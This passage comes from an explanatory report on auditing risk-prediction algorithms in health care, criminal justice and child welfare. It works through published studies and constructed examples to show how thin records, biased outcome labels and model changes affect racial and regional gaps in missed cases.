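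The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*, a summary by the research team, reports that even fitting a separate model for each race didn't close the gap. This also suggests that the shared model wasn't misreading age, since separate models should have helped if it were. The matching averages over all ages, so it could still miss differences at particular ages.

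The Veterans Health Administration could settle the question by comparing the expected and recorded numbers of deaths by race within each age band. The score is a percentile, but *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* explains that the model first produces a probability, which can be used to calculate expected deaths. The comparison should use recent data, because the published gap is from 2016.

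Even if age explains most of the gap, the score misses more than a third of the Black veterans who die, and better inputs might help it identify some of them. The researchers favor data on social conditions, and by 2023 were testing diagnosis codes for social problems, area statistics and outside data sets. Such data can also have gaps. *Health-Related Social Needs Screening Bias as a Health Equity Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that social-needs screening misses the people it is meant to identify because of clinicians' assumptions, patients' fears and language barriers.

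### Too few examples

Fitting a model means reducing its total error, and most of that error comes from the largest group, so a pattern found only in a small group has little influence on the result. In the Florida study, only 11% of patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, had the more complete records. A model fitted to those patients alone had an AUC of 0.932 for them. When Huang and colleagues fitted the model to all Medicare patients, the AUC for those with the more complete records fell to 0.688 because there were so few of them.

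Two models that estimate the risk of suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit showed a similar pattern by race. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a US health care organization, built the models using data from nearly 14 million visits in seven health systems. Kent's *Suicide Risk Prediction Models Could Perpetuate Racial Disparities* reports the models' AUC by group.

| Model | White | Race or ethnicity not recorded | American Indian or Alaska Native |
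|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.640 | 0.599 |
| Random forest | 0.812 | 0.676 | 0.642 |

By a rough calculation, a model with an AUC of 0.828 would miss about 62% of suicides, while one with an AUC of 0.599 would miss about 90%. This assumes that the scores in each group follow two bell curves of equal width, one for people who die by suicide and one for everyone else, and that the agency flags everyone who scores above the 95th percentile of the second curve.

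Yates Coley, who led the study, said that current methods maximize performance across the whole population, so accuracy is best in the largest group. But the small size of other groups may be only part of the problem. The researchers also noted that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care and are less likely to get a diagnosis when they reach it, so their records contain fewer warning signs. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents, which is an error in the outcome data. The model ranked patients with no recorded race nearly as poorly. These patients are unlikely to share a distinctive pattern of risk, but their records may contain little information.

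To test whether a group's small sample size is the problem, an auditor can fit a model to an equally small sample of only the largest group and check how well it ranks people by risk. If it still ranks them well, the small group's inputs or outcomes need attention first. Sample size was probably not the problem for the CAN score, whose data included almost 800,000 Black veterans. Giving those veterans more weight when fitting the model narrowed the gap only from 8.8 to 8.7 points.

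In its clinics, Kaiser Permanente uses different models that predict self-harm and suicide attempts, so their error rates may be quite different from those of the suicide models.

### Moving a model to another region

An agency that borrows a model may have records that differ from those used to fit it. *Developing and validating a machine-learning algorithm to predict opioid overdose* (Lo-Ciganic, Donohue and colleagues, 2022) is a rare test that reports recall separately for each place. The team built a model to predict overdoses in the next three months, using Pennsylvania Medicaid data for 2013 to 2016 and 284 possible inputs from prescriptions and health care visits. They then tested it on later Pennsylvania data and on data from Arizona.

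| Overdose model | Pennsylvania, 2017–18 | Arizona, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 318,585 | 391,959 |
| Had an overdose during the study period | 0.85% | 0.61% |
| AUC | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| Share flagged as high risk | 22.4% | 10% |
| Recall | 73% | 55% |
| False negative rate | 27% | 45% |

Lo-Ciganic and colleagues conclude that the model performed well in both states. It did rank people well, but it missed 27% of overdoses in Pennsylvania and 45% in Arizona. Most of that difference probably comes from how many people the model flagged. By the bell-curve calculation above, if it had flagged 22.4% of people in Arizona, it would have missed about 30% of overdoses there. An agency that moves a model to a new place should therefore check the share of people flagged before attributing a gap to the model's inputs.

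Medicaid data are also a favorable case, because insurers record prescriptions and visits in much the same form everywhere. A county with no linked jail or behavioral health records couldn't supply the inputs for a model like Allegheny's. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, argue that differences in population and available data limit how well such models transfer, and that it is better to build a model where it will be used. They did this for a new version of SPARRA, Scotland's emergency admission score, but it is harder for a small county with few cases of its own.

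There is little evidence on how well risk models transfer between regions. *A systematic review of machine learning applications* (2025) found that only 7% of 44 studies of opioid-related models (about three) reported a test on outside data. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have moved a public-sector risk model between counties, health boards or local authorities and reported its recall in each.

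Some projections assume that a model will transfer to other places. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) adds data about places to a model of postpartum depression, tested on 332,970 US mothers, and estimates that this could avoid about 1.5 million false alarms a year worldwide. The estimate assumes that scores have the same distribution in other countries as in the United States, which the paper acknowledges it cannot test. The place data also describe 2022 to 2024, while the births were from 2012 to 2021, so even the US results rely on data about what areas were like after the births.

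Until an agency has tested a borrowed model on its own past cases, it should treat the false negative rate as unknown.

### Checking the inputs

**Missing entries.** For each race and region, the auditor should calculate the share of people who were missing each important input on the day they were scored. Repeating this for people who later had the event is also useful, because only they count toward the false negative rate. The auditor also has to ask staff whether an empty field means "no" or "nobody asked". Where it could mean either, a second source can help, as insurance claims did in Florida. If there is no second source, the auditor can read a sample of paper files from each office.

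Audits can easily overlook people with no score. Liley and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the entries when preparing their data, mostly because the existing version of SPARRA had produced no score for that person on that date. The agency can't flag someone without a score, so an auditor should count events among unscored people as missed cases and report them in a separate row.

To check the predictive value of each important input, the auditor should compare how often the event happens to people with and without that input, separately in each group. Zink and colleagues found the problem with family history this way, although it did not show in the overall figures.

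Calculating the false negative rate separately for people with short and long records can show whether short records explain a regional gap. In a constructed example, the model misses 40% of cases with at least two years of records and 80% of cases with less.

| Constructed example | Region D | Region E |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with long records | 160 | 80 |
| Missed (40%) | 64 | 32 |
| Cases with short records | 40 | 120 |
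| Missed (80%) | 32 | 96 |
| Overall false negative rate | 48% | 64% |

The whole 16-point gap comes from region E's larger share of short records. The auditor should check why these records are short before anyone tries to lengthen them. Babies have short records in every region, so a region with many newborns can have a large share of short records even if nothing is wrong with its database.

**Features of missed cases.** Missed cases nearly always have fewer recorded risk factors than caught ones, which is why they scored low, so a sparse record is not evidence of poor data. The auditor should read the files of missed cases for facts that predate the score but are missing from the database, such as a hospital stay in another state. If 12 of 30 files in one region contain such facts, compared with 3 of 30 in another, the first region probably has a recording problem. The auditor can also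 use the breakdown of misses by cause that Thoma and colleagues used in Scotland.

A deletion test can estimate how much of a gap thin records could explain. The auditor takes the group with the best records and deletes entries at random until they are as incomplete as the other group's, then runs the model on them again with the same cut-off. If the gap in false negative rates between the groups is 15 points and the deletions raise the better-recorded group's rate by 5 points, thin records probably account for about a third of the gap. The test will understate the effect if entries in the real records aren't missing at random, for example because people in crisis are the ones who move between counties.

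## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

A false negative rate counts only the cases the model missed that somebody later recorded. If a parent hurts a child and nobody finds out, the database records the child as safe, and a low risk score looks like a correct prediction. Missing outcomes can therefore lower a group's measured false negative rate, and the region that overlooks the most cases may appear to have the best results. Missing inputs usually raise the measured rate, which makes the problem easier to notice.

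### How unrecorded cases change the rate

In a constructed example, two regions each have 200 true cases, and the model flags 100 in each region. The actual false negative rate is therefore 50% in both, but the rate an auditor would measure depends on which cases the agency records.

| Constructed example | Even recording, both regions | Uneven recording, region F | Uneven recording, region G |
|---|---|---|---|
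| Flagged cases on record | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Missed cases on record | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Measured false negative rate | 80 / 160 = 50% | 50 / 140 = 36% | 20 / 110 = 18% |

If each region records 80% of its cases whether or not the model flagged them, the auditor still measures a false negative rate of 50%, because leaving out the unrecorded cases reduces the missed cases and the total by the same proportion. But flags often affect recording. An investigator who visits a flagged family may find maltreatment that would otherwise stay hidden, while nobody visits an unflagged family. This uneven recording makes both measured rates too low, and region G, which overlooks the most cases, looks best.

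The size of the error depends on a single ratio. Let r be the chance that the agency records a missed case, divided by the chance that it records a flagged one:

measured FNR / (1 − measured FNR) = r × true FNR / (1 − true FNR)

In region G, r is 20% ÷ 90%, or 0.22. An agency that records few cases can still get the false negative rate right if r is close to 1. r can exceed 1, for example when the agency's help prevents the event in flagged cases. The formula assumes that every recorded case is real, so an auditor has to consider wrongful arrests and unnecessary removals separately.

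### Health spending as a stand-in for need

US health systems and insurers use commercial risk models to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. The model predicted what each patient's care would cost rather than how sick the patient would be. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

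Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the model rated as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

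The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an audit of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. The hypothetical example below shows how equal error rates for cost can hide unequal error rates for need. For simplicity, every patient the model flags has both high need and high cost.

| Constructed example | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 200 | 200 |
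| High need and high cost | 150 | 100 |
| Flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False negative rate for high cost | 60 / 150 = 40% | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| False negative rate for high need | 110 / 200 = 55% | 140 / 200 = 70% |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed standard validity checks as a label, since it reliably measures how much care people use.

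According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

An auditor can check for a biased label before an agency starts using a model, if the data include another possible label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a test based on how easily a model learns each label within each racial group. The paper applies the test to total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased label. The test is less useful if every available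 label has the same bias, as when a court has records of arrests and convictions but no independent record of offending.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Where people live can affect whether the police arrest them for the same behavior. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than White people who did. Another study it cites used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding, and found that ticketing differed between neighborhoods even after accounting for speeding.

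Reoffenders whom the police never arrest don't count as missed cases. In ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a White defendant who got a low score and reoffended without being arrested would count as a correct prediction. If the police were less likely to arrest low-scoring White reoffenders than high-scoring ones, the published false negative rate of 47.7% for White defendants is too low. The same could be true of the 28.0% rate for Black defendants, so without data on unrecorded offenses, nobody can say whether the real gap is wider or narrower than the published one.

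Arrest data can also mislead an agency that is choosing inputs. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But any new offense is also more likely to lead to an arrest, so a model that uses neighborhood as an input may give that person the higher score.

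Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show in a simulation that adding a person's neighborhood to a model always improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of offending if neighborhood and behavior are only weakly related. They recommend leaving out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. An agency that adds the police district to its model could thus see the false negative rate measured from arrests fall while the model misses more people who reoffend.

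To apply the rule, an agency must make an assumption about offending that it usually can't check. Even with real data on 25,918 felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who reoffended. If offending really is much more common in the heavily policed area, leaving out the neighborhood would make the model worse.

### Foster placement as a stand-in for maltreatment

Agencies have no complete record of child maltreatment, so the Allegheny and Los Angeles models predict the agency's decision to place a child in foster care. Dinh (2021), in *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, explains how modelers chose the same label for a tool that scores newborns in one US jurisdiction. (One of the Allegheny model's developers co-supervised this dissertation.) The modelers tested referrals, case openings and several kinds of placement before choosing placement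 by age three. They argued that harm before that age has lasting effects and that early help can prevent a placement. They had no usable data on abuse itself, and deaths were too rare, with about 6 per 1,000 children compared with 18 placements per 1,000.

The modelers also found placement easier to predict than the alternatives, which is a weaker reason for choosing it. Placement may be easy to predict because caseworkers see and react to many of the same records the model uses. The modelers acknowledged that if an agency is poor at finding children in danger, a model trained on its removals "might not actually identify children at true risk of harm." The tool flagged the 5% of newborns it scored as highest risk and missed 46% of later placements, but the 46% doesn't measure the share of children in danger it missed.

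ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny model using the county's data and model weights, raises the same objection. It describes a feedback loop in which a high score can lead to an investigation, the investigation can lead to a removal, and the removal then counts as evidence that the score was right. This loop is very unlikely to have affected the training and test data that ACLU analyzed, because those data cover calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had the model. It becomes a problem when the county tests or refits the model on later calls.

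Much of the ACLU's audit concerns other design choices. The model scores each child, but hotline staff see one result per household, which depends on the highest-scoring child. The ACLU calculated that the county's rules would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high risk, and household size didn't explain the difference. The developers had generally reported the model's accuracy for individual children. When the ACLU assessed it for households, AUC was sometimes lower, and the false positive rate and racial gaps were sometimes larger. Household scores should also reduce missed cases, since a low-scoring child gets an investigation if a sibling scores high, but the audit concentrated on AUC and false positives.

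The ACLU also questioned particular inputs. In the county's data, 27% of calls about Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of calls about other households. Refitting the model without juvenile probation data reduced AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. This AUC measures how well the model predicts removals, which may not match actual harm. If caseworkers hold a probation record against a family, the record will predict removal better than it predicts harm. Such a small loss, even in predicting removals, is a good argument for dropping the data. The county should still check how dropping it affects missed cases at the actual cut-off, because AUC may not reveal a change there.

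The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023, but neither the county nor the model's designers responded, according to the ACLU of Florida. The county had defended the model in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017). There it agreed with two outside ethicists that not using the model would raise significant ethical issues, because the model was more accurate than existing decisions. But that accuracy was measured against events in the county's own records, so the argument doesn't answer the objection to the label. The developers answered it better in 2020 by comparing the scores with injuries treated at hospitals.

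### Different placement rates at the same risk

Michigan provides unusually good evidence of how far foster care placement can depart from risk. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations from 2008 to 2019. They compared Black and White children with the same potential for later maltreatment, measured by whether there would be another investigation within six months if the child stayed at home. Where there would be another investigation, 8.5% of calls about Black children and 4.5% of calls about White children led to foster care. Among the other calls, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Hotline staff accounted for 13% to 19% of the overall gap and investigators for the rest.

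Baron and colleagues suggest that the state may be failing White children by leaving them in dangerous homes, because earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved outcomes for children at risk. In a later national study, *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), four of the five researchers are more cautious and note that the long-term effects of foster care vary by place and period.

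In training data based on these placements, cases would appear almost twice as common among Black children as among White children with the same potential for maltreatment. This undermines any explanation of a gap in error rates that relies on different base rates. But it doesn't show which group's measured false negative rate is further from the truth, because that depends on r within each group. If Michigan placed 8.5% of the Black children with this potential regardless of their score, the measured rate for Black children would be correct, even though the label missed the other 91.5%.

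A new investigation is also an imperfect sign of maltreatment. If people report Black families more readily, new investigations will overstate the risk to Black children who stay at home, and the real placement gap will be larger than estimated. The national study therefore repeated the analysis with substantiated investigations and with later placements. The gap remained, and was even more concentrated among children with the potential for maltreatment.

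The way race is recorded can also hide part of the gap. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024) links 220,832 investigations to school records in which families had stated their child's race. Investigators had recorded a different race for 11% of the children whose families described them as Black and 9% of those whose families described them as White, usually "multiracial" or another category that the original Michigan study left out. Among children with the potential for maltreatment, the gap in investigators' placement decisions was 8.3 percentage points when measured with the families' answers. Using the investigators' entries instead hid about 24% of that gap. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly ±7 points around the 8.3-point gap.

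### Overdoses outside the agency's records

The study of 84,473 veterans with similar STORM scores, from the previous section, shows how care elsewhere can affect both a score and the test of that score. The researchers followed the veterans for six months and excluded the top 5% of scores because those veterans might have had case reviews that could have changed their outcomes.

White veterans were more likely to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event than Black veterans with similar scores, and more likely to die than Black, Hispanic or Asian veterans, even after the researchers adjusted for medical facility, age and sex. If the cut-off for review is the top 5%, all of these events were missed. The study covers only a narrow range of scores, so it doesn't give a false negative rate for any group.

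The Incidental Economist notes that the study may understate the differences in overdoses and suicide-related events, because it used only the agency's own data and White veterans get more care elsewhere. Suppose the agency recorded 50 events per 1,000 White veterans and 40 per 1,000 Black veterans. If it recorded 80% of the events among White veterans and 90% among Black veterans, the true rates would be 62.5 and 44.4 per 1,000, and the difference would be about 18 instead of 10.

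Outside care could thus make White veterans' scores too low and then hide some of the resulting misses. Deaths are probably a better test because they are harder to overlook. They also show that White veterans were at higher risk than their scores suggest. The pattern was less clear among veterans under 65, where only Hispanic veterans had significantly lower odds of death than White veterans.

### When regions remove children for different reasons

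Two regions can have different false negative rates because their caseworkers have different standards for removing a child. In a hypothetical example, two counties each have 100 children in severe danger and 200 in moderate danger. In both counties, the model flags 80 children from each group.

Suppose a risk model works equally well in two counties. The first county removes only the children in severe danger, and the model fails to flag 20 of the 100 children removed, a false negative rate of 20%. The second also removes half of the children in moderate danger, regardless of score, which adds 40 flagged and 60 unflagged removals. The model now misses 80 of 200, or 40%. The second county's rate is twice as high because it acts on less serious danger. An auditor can separate removal practice from model failure by comparing the counties on a narrower event that both treat alike, such as removal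 after a serious injury.

Foster care placement practices differ widely between states. The national foster care study covered 23 million investigations in 45 states. In 37 of them, Black children were more likely to enter foster care than White children with the same potential for maltreatment. In the other eight, including Florida and Missouri, White children were estimated to be more likely to enter. Practice also changes over time. Between 2008 and 2020, the share of investigated Black children who entered foster care fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, while the share for White children stayed at about 5.5%. A false negative rate that covers many years combines these different practices.

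States also differ in what they report. New York never reports foster care placements to the national database, so the researchers excluded the state. An analyst who treated the blank entries as "no" would wrongly count no removals in New York, and therefore no false negatives.

### When nobody investigated

Michigan's hotline staff screen out about 40% of calls without an investigation. A child in one of those calls can enter foster care only after another report, so a label based on removal may never show that the child was in danger. Allegheny's model has the same problem. Its developers fitted and tested it on calls that staff had sent for investigation, but staff use its scores to decide which calls to send.

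An auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible false negative rates. The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 calls. A case is a call about a child who was in danger, and the agency knows whether a call is a case only if it investigated the call.

| Constructed example | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated calls | 200 | 400 |
| Cases among them | 40 | 20 |
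| Screened-out calls, outcome unknown | 100 | 300 |

The false negative rate among the investigated calls is 20 / 60, or 33%. The rate for all calls would be lowest if all 100 flagged calls that weren't investigated were cases and none of the 300 unflagged ones were, which gives 20 / 160, or 13%. It would be highest if none of those flagged calls were cases and all of the unflagged ones were, which gives 320 / 360, or 89%.

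That range is too wide to be useful, but a modest assumption narrows it. Hotline staff presumably try to screen out the safer calls. If screened-out calls are no riskier than investigated calls with the same flag status, at most 20% of the 100 screened-out flagged calls and 5% of the 300 screened-out unflagged calls were cases. The lowest possible false negative rate is then 20 / 80, or 25%, and the highest is 35 / 75, or 47%. The assumption could fail in an office where staff often dismiss calls from certain callers or neighborhoods.

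The auditor should calculate these ranges for each race and region. If the ranges for two groups overlap, the data don't establish which group has the higher rate.

The national foster care study used similar bounds for a different missing outcome, what would have happened at home to children who entered foster care. The researchers assumed for the lower bound that these children would have faced another investigation as often as children who stayed at home, and for the upper bound that all of them would have. Only 6.2% of investigated children entered foster care, so the bounds were narrow. The racial gap in placement was between 0.17 and 1.66 percentage points, so it was above zero even under the least favorable combination of assumptions.

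### Outcomes the agency doesn't control

Another way to test a label is to compare the scores with events that someone else records, as the developers of the Allegheny model did with hospital visits for injuries. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), they calculated scores for 83,311 referrals involving 47,305 children between 2010 and 2016, before the county used the model. If high-scoring children have more injuries than low-scoring ones, the scores must reflect something besides caseworkers' habits.

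Such a comparison can support the model as a whole without testing for a racial gap. To measure the gap, an auditor would find what share of the injured children in each group scored below the cut-off. Many injuries are accidents that no model could predict, so this false negative rate will be high in every group, and the difference between groups is more informative than the rate itself. Neglect often causes no injury, so this measure will miss many cases of it.

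The auditor should count all serious injuries, not just those that doctors attribute to abuse. Baron and colleagues cite research on childhood fractures that found racial differences in how doctors evaluate possible abuse, so a label that depends on a doctor's judgment could have the same bias as one that depends on a caseworker's. Recording deaths requires less judgment, but few counties have enough deaths to compare groups.

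### Sensitivity analysis

When there is no outside record, an auditor can ask how uneven the recording would have to be to change the conclusion. In Los Angeles, the measured false negative rate was 51.6% for Black children and 58.2% for White children. The table shows what the true rates would be under different assumptions, calculated with the formula for r, if placement is an incomplete record of children in danger.

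| Assumed value of r | True rate, Black children | True rate, White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both groups | 51.6% | 58.2% | 6.6 points |
| 0.77 for Black children, 1 for White children | 58.1% | 58.2% | about 0 |
| 1 for Black children, 0.77 for White children | 51.6% | 64.4% | 12.8 points |
| 0.5 for both groups | 68.1% | 73.6% | 5.5 points |

The gap in false negative rates between Black and White children disappears if the county is 23% less likely to place a Black child the model missed than an equally endangered Black child it flagged, and there is no such difference for White children. If the same difference affects only White children, the gap nearly doubles. If it affects both groups equally, the gap stays about the same, even though the model misses far more children than recorded.

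The auditor has to judge which values of r are plausible. Experienced caseworkers could review a random sample of flagged and unflagged files from each group and count the cases missing from the records. Reviewers can also overlook maltreatment that nobody reported, so a range of plausible values reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected rate.

### Comparing decision-makers assigned at random

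Michigan's hotline sends each call to the staff member who has waited longest for one, and local offices assign most investigations in rotation. Investigators in the same area therefore get similar families on average, but some remove children much more often than others. When an investigator removes almost no children, researchers can see what happens at home to nearly all the children in that investigator's cases. Baron and colleagues used these differences in removal rates to estimate each group's risk.

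In a constructed example, three investigators remove 6%, 4% and 2% of children. Among the children who stay at home, 14%, 15% and 16% have a new investigation within six months. The rate rises as removals fall because more of the children at high risk stay at home. Extending this trend to an investigator who removes nobody gives 17%, which estimates the risk for all children, including those the three investigators removed.

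An auditor could make this estimate separately for flagged and unflagged children. Suppose the estimated risk is 45% for 200 flagged children and 10% for 800 unflagged ones. The model would then have flagged 90 cases and missed 80, for a false negative rate of 80 / 170, or 47%. Repeating the calculation for each race gives a gap that doesn't depend on whom the agency removed.

The method works only if investigators get similar families. Baron and colleagues therefore excluded sexual abuse cases, which tend to go to more experienced investigators, and repeat reports, which often go back to the family's previous investigator. They also had to assume that investigators affect later maltreatment only by deciding whether to remove the child. An investigator who is good at getting parents into treatment would violate this assumption, though few Michigan families seem to take up the services that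 investigators recommend. The estimates can't correct for maltreatment that nobody reports. They also require many investigators with large caseloads, so a county with few investigators should rely on bounds instead.

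## Changing the data, the outcome and the training

Once an audit has found the likely cause of a gap, the developer can change the model before anyone touches the cut-offs. Better outcomes and better data can help a model rank people by risk, so that it misses fewer cases in total. Most other changes raise one group's scores relative to another's, which mainly moves missed cases between groups. It makes sense to try them in roughly this order:

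| Change | Cause it addresses | Usual effect on false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcome label | Biased or incomplete outcomes | Changes who counts as a case, so measured rates can move either way |
| Better data | Thin or uninformative records | Lowers the rate most where the new data add most |
| Race or region as an input | Scores too low for a whole group | Lowers that group's rate and raises the others' |
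| Separate models or group-specific terms | Inputs that predict differently in each group | Lowers the rate in groups with many cases, and is unpredictable in small ones |
| Reweighting | Too few examples, or under-recorded cases | Lowers the rate where cases gain weight and raises it where they lose weight |
| Penalty on the gap | None in particular | Narrows the gap, often by adding misses in the better-served group |

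The developer should test each version on the same held-out people and with the same number of flags. Otherwise, a version that simply flags more people will look better. How a gap closes also matters, because a model can equalize the false negative rates by missing more people in the group that had the lowest rate.

### A better outcome label

If the recorded outcome leaves out many of one group's cases, the other changes will mostly make the model better at predicting the wrong event. For example, White women in the United States are more likely than Black and Latina women to start mental health care after a birth, so diagnoses and prescriptions for depression after childbirth partly reflect who got care. Earlier models trained on these records predicted higher risk for White women than for Black women, even after attempts to correct the bias.

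*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used a different label, a positive result on the depression questionnaire that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles routinely gives patients after a live birth. The team trained models to predict whether each of 19,430 patients would screen positive. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely to screen positive than non-Hispanic White patients, and the models' false negative rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients.

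This doesn't show how much the new label helped, because the team didn't train a model on diagnoses for the same patients. A developer could measure this by fitting one model to each label and testing both against the better label. The questionnaire has its own bias. Earlier research found that low-income Black women in cities report milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. The hospital's low cut-offs for a positive screen may catch some of the cases that these milder reports would otherwise hide.

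The new label was also hard to predict, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.64. Earlier models reached up to 0.93, and many of them used diagnoses as the label or past screening results as an input. A model trained on diagnoses can score well by predicting who sees a doctor, so the higher AUC isn't a good reason to go back to that label.

The length of the follow-up period is also part of the label. In a New Zealand doctoral thesis, *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) predicted further child protection events among children who had been reported to the authorities. At a 50% cut-off, the false negative rate was 43% for events within two years and 22% for events within four years. Most of this improvement probably came from flagging more children. More children have an event in four years than in two (58% compared with 47%), so more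 scores pass the cut-off. The published figures imply that the share of children flagged rose from about 42% to 65%.

### Better data

Many US states have recently improved their Medicaid records. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024) tested what the better records could add to predictions of who would go to an emergency department or hospital within six months for a problem that primary care might have handled. Outreach programs use such predictions to offer people a regular doctor. The sample included 10 million patients from 26 states and Washington, D.C.

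The table shows recall as the team added inputs. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and can pick up interactions between inputs.

| Inputs, each row adding to the one above | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and clinical history | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Total past use of care and its trend | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Social conditions in the county | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| The patient's own social circumstances | 6.7% | 11.3% |

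Changing the method alone had almost no effect. The county data helped only XGBoost, which, for example, gave poor air quality more weight for people with lung disease.

Part of the rise in recall from 3.4% to 11.3%, which Patel and colleagues describe as a tripling, came from flagging more people. The published precision and recall imply that the best model flagged about 1.5% of patients, compared with 0.8% for the original model. If it had flagged only as many as the original, its recall would have been about 6% or 7%, which is still a large improvement but leaves the false negative rate above 90%.

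The study's best model had a recall of 9.7% for Black patients, 8.9% for White patients, 6.5% for Hispanic patients and 6.3% for other groups. All four figures are below the overall recall, which is possible only if recall was much higher among the quarter of patients with no recorded race, or if the figures come from different versions of the model.

Patel and colleagues conclude that their approach reversed a bias against Black patients in the standard cost-based model. But their figures for that model are errors in predicted costs, so they don't show how much the new data changed the racial gap in missed cases. Hispanic patients remained worse served than White patients even with the best inputs. Better data narrow a gap only if they add more information about the group whose cases are missed more often, so a developer should check this before an agency pays for a new data source.

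### Race as an input

As the family-history study showed, adding race to a simple model can correct scores that are too low for a whole group, but it hardly changes the ranking within the group.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect on missed cases. It used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. Doctors could use such a model to decide who needs closer monitoring. Because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test, the team set the cut-off at a 5% risk, which flagged roughly three-quarters of patients.

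| False negative rate | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Race interacting with every input | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Separate model for each group | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 8.5% |

Without race as an input, the model had a higher false negative rate for every minority group than for White patients. Including race lowered the rate for all three minority groups and more than doubled it for White patients, while the overall rate stayed the same. A rough calculation from the recurrence rates suggests that the model missed about 34 recurrences with or without race, but that including it led to about ten more misses among White patients and ten fewer among all other patients.

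The numbers behind these percentages are small. Only about 60 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall in their false negative rate from 10.0% to 1.6% means about one missed patient instead of six. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, because the rate fell much further for Asian or Pacific Islander patients than for Hispanic patients, who still had the highest rate. Meanwhile, among Asian or Pacific Islander patients whose cancer didn't return, the share wrongly flagged rose from 64% to 82%.

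Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. They have good evidence that calibration improved markedly among Black patients, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap in missed cases.

Two larger studies also found that removing race led to more missed cases among Black patients. In the Medicaid study, recall for Black patients fell but stayed above recall for White patients. The other study, Brown and colleagues' *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025), used 191,943 births in Arkansas to predict which babies would weigh less than 2,500 grams. Health plans could use the predictions to offer extra support during pregnancy. About 14% of babies born to Black mothers had a low birth weight, compared with 7% for White mothers. A model with race as an input caught more of the cases among Black mothers than a model without it, because it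 gave these mothers higher scores.

### The dispute over race in health tools

Many hospitals are nevertheless taking race out of their clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how this shift has spread to more specialties and institutions in recent years. CERCA, a New York City program, has helped seven health systems drop the race adjustment from one of the program's three priority algorithms.

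The best-known case is a race-based calculation of kidney function that delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). It gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, so they looked healthier and qualified later. Twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area have agreed to drop race adjustments from four algorithms. According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, 721 patients have moved onto or up the transplant list since the systems switched to a race-free kidney equation.

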